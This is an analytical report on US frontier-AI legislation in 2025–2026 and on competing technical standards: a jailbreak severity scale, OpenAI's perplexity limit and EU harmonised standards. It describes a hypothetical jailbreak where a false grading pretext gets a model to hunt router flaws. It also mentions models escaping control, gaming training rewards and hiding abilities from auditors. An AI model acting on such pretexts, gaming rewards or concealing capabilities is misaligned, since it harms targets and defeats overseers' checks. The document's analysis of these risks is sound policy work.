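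In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. Its later blueprint for a federal law offers more, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these measures depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws on the day a bill passed, but the audits could not start until those methods were developed, companies would get relief from state rules before they had to undergo audits.

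### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

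Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the proposed ban on state AI laws to federal broadband money, so a state could keep its laws if it gave up some funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then rejected it because she thought it still endangered laws protecting children and musicians. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that count suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was certain to fail.

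House Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and gave up in December. President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Lasting preemption still required an act of Congress, so the order also called for a legislative proposal.

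### Audits in exchange for a three-year freeze

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) made the first serious attempt at a trade by publishing a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to support the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

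In exchange for the freeze, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months. SB 53 had lost its audit requirement a year earlier, probably because of lobbying, so the federal draft was stricter on this point than the law it would have displaced. Its penalties were also higher. Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Under the federal draft, a developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could have owed $30 million. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it.

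Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined in releasing the draft. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, which wanted preemption, had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The sponsors therefore had to defend the requirements to the White House, while persuading the Democratic commission to accept preemption in exchange for them.

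The freeze also depended on distinguishing AI development from deployment, which is hard to do. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asks where one ends and the other begins. A state rule on how hospitals use a chatbot is about deployment, and a rule on how a company trains a model is about development, but a duty to test a model just before its release could be either. Developers would most like to displace state rules of this last kind.

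In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set duties by developer size and create "a uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways the bill was stricter than the June draft. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident would not require actual harm. Large developers would appear in a public registry and disclose their owners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the AI auditors were still independent of the companies.

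Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The autumn talks in the Senate

In September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were already negotiating.

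The text of the senators' bill is not public. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it using a Reuters report based on aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The bill would also override state AI laws.

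OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried the talks would let the industry police itself. The bill included a power to block models, but the senators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have. If the companies controlled the tests used to enforce it, the bill's duty of care might be weak in practice. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

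The large developers and their investors all favour some kind of national law, but they differ over how much they would accept in return for it.

| Company or investor | Position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports the Senate talks; offers evaluations, transparency reports and audits |
| Anthropic | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; says only a very strong federal standard justifies overriding state safety laws |
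| Google | Lobbied for the moratorium; wants national rules for frontier models |
| Meta | Lobbied for the moratorium; set up political committees to oppose strict state AI laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Wants Congress to govern the development of models and states to police harmful uses |

In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They did not want Congress to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

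*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled and that a bipartisan bill might not appear before the November election. Other AI bills in the Senate included one from John Kennedy that would require a shutdown mechanism and one from Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

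### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Companies often suggest legislative language, but outsiders rarely see it, so the draft is unusually good evidence of what a developer was willing to accept.

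Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have 72 hours to tell the department. To stop the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own case.

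The court could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

In June, the department took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in an afternoon. To do that under the draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge that a technique for finding software flaws posed an imminent billion-dollar risk. They would probably have lost, because Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It is unclear whether the draft would have ruled out another export-control directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending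 a model, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it left export controls and other national security powers in place.

#### The objections and Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. His first complaint is that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete for developers' business by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

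Hashim also thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

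The third problem was that the rules could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, and the states would have lost much of their power to act. Only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim did find some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on the security of AI companies, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

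*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's lengthy reply. He said Anthropic would revise the text on preemption to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He argued that a power as substantial as blocking needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody could use it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

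The point about thresholds is accurate but doesn't fully answer the criticism. California uses those figures mainly to decide which risks a developer must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act, where they matter much more. Cimino's worry about abuse is easier to defend, since the Fable directive came without a hearing or a published standard. Mowshowitz answers that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. A law could allow that and still require a hearing within days, which would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June.

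In December, Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account may be true, but the company's spokesperson had defended the draft in October as "sensible policies".

#### Does Anthropic want rules that exclude rivals?

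In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being mainly responsible for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

Amodei's reply is strong on start-ups but leaves open whether Anthropic wants to burden its larger rivals. The leaked bill suggests that it doesn't, or at least that this was not its priority. Anthropic proposed cheap audits by unlicensed auditors and a regulator that could not add requirements, whereas a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want expensive audits by a few licensed firms and a regulator that could keep adding requirements. Hashim and Mowshowitz both read the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself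 from the government, which fits these terms better. That motive is also self-interested, and the draft would have weakened the rules for every developer.

### What the companies spend

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, a record for both. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million, up 26% on the previous quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, up almost 18%. Nvidia spent $1.25 million. Meta spent $5.99 million, nearly twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even after a 15% cut.

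Spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). These figures don't match Stan's, which add up to $4.42 million for the three companies in the second quarter. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, so comparing $7.5 million with Stan's total would greatly exaggerate the rise. The difference may come from payments to outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports.

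Lobbying reports also name the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The reports leave out most advertising and grants to research groups. The sums are small for these companies. Anthropic's $1.97 million was about 1% of its average daily revenue in the following quarter, so money can hardly have limited its lobbying.

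#### Election spending and Alex Bores

Much larger sums go to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates), said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a national AI framework and opposes state-by-state regulation. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated with his wife. Brockman's donations are personal, so they are imperfect evidence of OpenAI's position.

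On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead the group. As a nonprofit, it generally does not have to name its donors, and this gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

The two groups opposed each other in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. By February it had spent about $1.1 million against him, while a committee tied to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and its contracts with immigration authorities, not his AI bill. The primary was therefore a poor test of what voters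 thought about AI safety. Other legislators could still conclude that sponsoring such a bill might bring an expensive campaign against them, even if voters never heard about the bill.

The support did not make Bores an ally on everything. Hashim cites him among the critics of Anthropic's leaked draft.

#### What the spending shows

The side that wants lighter rules has more money, but Anthropic's $20 million went to the other side, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". It is harder to show what effect the larger sum has had. The companies and investors who wanted preemption lost in the Senate in July 2025 and failed again with the defence bill that December. They should have done better if spending decided such questions. But companies that dislike strict rules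 also benefit when Congress does nothing, so it is difficult to tell whether the lack of a law is a defeat or a success for them. The White House's opposition, party divisions and the election calendar could each explain why no bill passed.

Money is only one way to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture its regulators. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, for example through funding, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven mentioned the effect of the industry's status on officials, and seven mentioned the industry's influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would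 produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

The study gives a useful list of channels to look for, but it measured the beliefs of a small group of experts rather than what companies had achieved. It also predates most of the events in Congress. Anthropic's draft shows two of the study's channels working together. Congressional offices wanted legislative text on a technical subject, and the company that supplied it could start the discussion from its preferred terms. The leak exposed the draft to criticism before any member had introduced it, and Anthropic promised changes within days. If the text had stayed confidential, outsiders might not have seen those terms until legislators had adopted them.

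### The bills pending in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a sponsor, though the two were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

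| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Evaluation by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Evaluation by independent organisations; government approval required | Testing by government staff inside the company, including before internal use; models must meet federal standards |
| Power over dangerous models | Government can block them | Government can refuse approval or block them | Commerce secretary can block them and issue emergency orders to halt them |
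| After release | July version: incident reports within 72 hours and continuing assessments | Continued oversight by a new regulator | Incident reports; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The row on state laws marks the biggest change since June, when preemption brought Obernolte and Trahan together. Jacobs now calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Even Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The act also comes closest to what the advocacy groups requested in September, with standards set by the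 government and a floor for the states.

The bill goes further than the other two in regulating the pace of development. It would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about five months, so several generations of models could reach the market before the standards applied.

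Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to introduce them in the next one. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft in early December. Democrats will control the next Congress, which helps bills without preemption, but Trump can veto anything they pass. The companies also have less to offer Congress in return for preemption than they did in June. They could offer to accept outside safety audits, but Trump's Super Intelligence Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

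## How rival developers influence technical standards

The bills pending in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model, but how danger is measured can determine who may sell. Software security offers a precedent. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and under the payment card industry's rules, a merchant generally fails its security scan if it finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. The specialists who wrote the formula therefore have some influence over which online shops must fix their systems to pass.

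AI has no established equivalent. In June 2026 Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described American policy as a series of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. Developers have since proposed their own measures. The European Union assigned the writing of standards to private standards bodies, where developers and their customers help write them.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

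When Anthropic and the government argued over the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, they had no agreed way to describe how serious it was. On June 30 Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and invited other developers to join. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

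After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak earns points on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models;
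- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The points add up to a provisional level. The scorer can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

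Suppose a researcher finds that a model will look for flaws in home routers if the user claims to be grading students' code. The model finds flaws that previously only specialists could find, so the capability gain is high. The trick works on many routers but on no other kind of target, so its breadth is moderate. It works on the first try, so it is easy to weaponise. The researcher has told only the developer, so discoverability is low.

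If someone posts the prompt on a public forum, discoverability reaches its maximum and the level may rise. If free tools can find the same flaws a year later, the capability gain and the level both fall to zero, although the model's answers have not changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious. It would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

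This rule would have helped Anthropic in June, because the company's tests of weaker models on the same tasks suggest that the jailbreak added little or no capability. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and its draft does not specify who would score jailbreaks. If the developer scored jailbreaks of its own model, officials would have little reason to trust a score of zero capability gain.

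#### How the weights could favour a firm

The draft adds up the points, so criteria with higher maximum scores count for more. The table shows two invented jailbreaks, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4. One affects a frontier model and gives attackers powerful help, but it is narrow, difficult to use and hard to find. The other affects a weaker model and gives attackers little they did not already have, but it is broad, easy to use and easy to find.

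| | Jailbreak of a frontier model | Jailbreak of a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 7 | 10 |
| Total if capability gain counts three times | 15 | 12 |

If a government suspended any model with a jailbreak that scored 10 or more, it would suspend only the weaker model if all the scoring factors had equal weight. If capability gain counted three times as much, it would suspend both models, and if it also raised the threshold to 13, it would suspend only the frontier model. A company at the frontier would therefore prefer equal weights, and a company a year behind would want capability gain to count for more.

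Smaller choices in the draft also favour particular firms. A technique can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which helps companies that can pay researchers for private reports. Scorers can raise the level if no fix is expected soon, which would hurt developers of open models, who can't update copies people have already downloaded.

0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI models, has a rival formula that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the share of tested vendors and models that a technique affects makes up 40% of the score. The rest depends equally on how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that gets full marks on both of those but affects one vendor out of five and one model out of ten would score 6.65, while one that gets half marks on both but affects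 every vendor and model would score 7. A company with a serious flaw that no other company has would therefore do better under 0DIN's formula than under Anthropic's draft, where a flaw that exposes the same ability in many companies' models may count for less because attackers have other ways to get that ability.

The three partners that Anthropic named all sell Claude through their cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in keeping it available, although they also compete with Anthropic. Neither announcement names OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Those companies may have declined, or they may not have been in Project Glasswing when the work began. Anthropic called its fuller version an early draft and asked for criticism, and no later version appears to be public.

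### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a standard that would apply before a model is finished. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

A language model predicts the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how badly it does. For each token that actually came next, take the probability the model had given it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss:

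perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

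OpenAI measures a model's loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, on company code held out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss uses natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

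Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that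 it had enough safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

The use of perplexity as a measure of intelligence may still enter government policy. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Altman wrote that its signatories had agreed to establish safety standards and that discussing perplexity could help (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

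#### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

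The evidence for the first objection is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a third model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over those years.

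In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect in open reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity would then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for closed models, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

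Developers could game a measure of pre-training perplexity in several ways. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

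Overconfidence can also make a capable model look weak. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. One is right eight times and always gives its choice a probability of 70%. The other is right nine times and always gives its choice 99.9%. The second is more accurate, but its one mistake raises its perplexity to 2.0, which is worse than the first model's 1.7. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Under a limit based on perplexity, the developer of the more accurate but overconfident model would have more room to keep training.

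The third objection matters most for safety. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend, and Kaplan warned that relying on it more "may be a more dangerous path". A limit could therefore make models less safe at a given level of ability, even if it slowed progress overall.

These objections apply mainly to a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements and acknowledged that it misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues also think the proposal is incomplete and can be gamed, but they would still support it if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

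#### Which firms would it constrain?

If every developer used its own tokens, the limit would constrain Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better.

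Developers can't compare their results because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. They could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

If measured fairly, the pretraining limit would first constrain whichever company had the best pretraining. OpenAI's loss is falling quickly, so it might soon be restricting itself, and publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. But the limit would also stop rivals from overtaking OpenAI in pretraining, while OpenAI could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Companies further behind could catch up until they reached the limit, and a company that refused to join could exceed it.

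Research would continue during the pause. Larsen and colleagues expect developers to accumulate better training methods that they are not allowed to use at full scale. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, progress could then be very fast, so a long pause might end with an abrupt jump.

Kaplan's post also raises the idea of outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Evaluators who test finished models would detect gains from reinforcement learning, so they would constrain companies that are strong at any stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed something that would be relatively easy for them to adopt. OpenAI has tracked perplexity internally since at least 2019, and Anthropic had already agreed to accept embedded evaluators.

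### Harmonised standards in the EU

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write many of the technical standards behind EU product law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts these standards.

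A standard gains legal force when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those, and regulators can still rebut the presumption. Signing the Code of Practice does not give a company this presumption of conformity.

Companies can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance another way, but this may delay a sale. Under the Act, a company that makes certain biometric systems can assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside certification body has to assess it before the sale. A small company with an unusual design might have to wait for this assessment, while a competitor whose design matched the standard could start selling.

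The standards affect frontier developers mainly through their customers. Suppose a bank wants to build a lending tool on another company's model. If the standard on data quality requires detailed records of the training data, the bank will choose a developer that can supply them. If it allows test results instead, a developer that keeps its data secret can still compete.

#### Who sits on the committee

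National standards bodies nominate JTC 21's experts and cast the formal votes. Participation takes a lot of time, which large companies can more easily pay for, and a multinational can send employees through the standards bodies of several countries. European groups representing consumers, workers and the environment can join discussions but can't vote.

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, of the 143 committee members it had identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The companies included Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The group objected to letting a private body make decisions that affect fundamental rights.

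These figures show who had the opportunity to influence the standards, but not who wrote which clause. Companies also have different interests. A German manufacturer that buys AI models may want their developers to document more, while the developers want to document less. It is especially hard to tell whose interests consultants represent, because outsiders may not know who their clients are.

#### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

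The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public consultation could skip the final vote. Even with these measures, CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish only towards the end of 2026, after the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2.

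In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, the rules would start once standards and other compliance tools were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 sets fixed dates instead. Rules for uses such as hiring and lending now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than first planned.

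Companies on the committee therefore benefited from its lateness, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The Commission requested the standards before legislators had agreed on the final Act, so the experts began work while the law could still change. They also had to turn principles such as non-discrimination into engineering requirements, which is unusual work for a standards body. The fixed dates at least improve the incentives. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could have gained more time if the standards were late again, whereas now it would have to comply without them.

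### Partners, competitors and committees

Anthropic and its partners worked fastest, announcing their four criteria 18 days after the export-control directive. They could move quickly because Anthropic had invited companies it already worked with, so its fiercest competitors had no obvious part in the first draft. If governments adopt the scale, those competitors will have to argue for changes to a text others wrote.

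The exchange over perplexity was more open because OpenAI and Anthropic each published data and arguments that outsiders could criticise. But each company can reject the other's measure and keep recommending the one that suits it. JTC 21 is much slower than either company, but it holds formal votes and public consultations, and it can produce a standard with legal effect. China's drafting committee also includes developers, but officials there run their own tests with questions the companies do not see.

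Developers know things that nobody else does. Anthropic can see how people try to get around its classifiers, and only OpenAI could publish the loss of its unreleased models. Outsiders without this knowledge may demand the impossible, as American officials reportedly did in June when they asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Developers also have to implement the standard, so they are likely to notice early if a test is too slow or expensive.

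The perplexity debate suggests that outsiders lack data more than expertise. Davidmanheim identified the problem with tokens on the day Pachocki published his essay. METR analysed the acceleration two days later, and Larsen and colleagues described ways to game the limit before Kaplan replied. They could do this because OpenAI had released figures for 13 models. If companies had to publish the data behind any standard they proposed, more people could check whether it favoured them.

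Other safeguards would separate the drafting of a standard from its enforcement. Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors to examine companies' training methods and datasets, and perhaps to train a model further to check whether its developer has hidden some of its abilities. For the jailbreak scale, an independent body could score each finding and publish its reasons once the developer had fixed the flaw. It could also set the scale's weights before it knew whose model they would affect.

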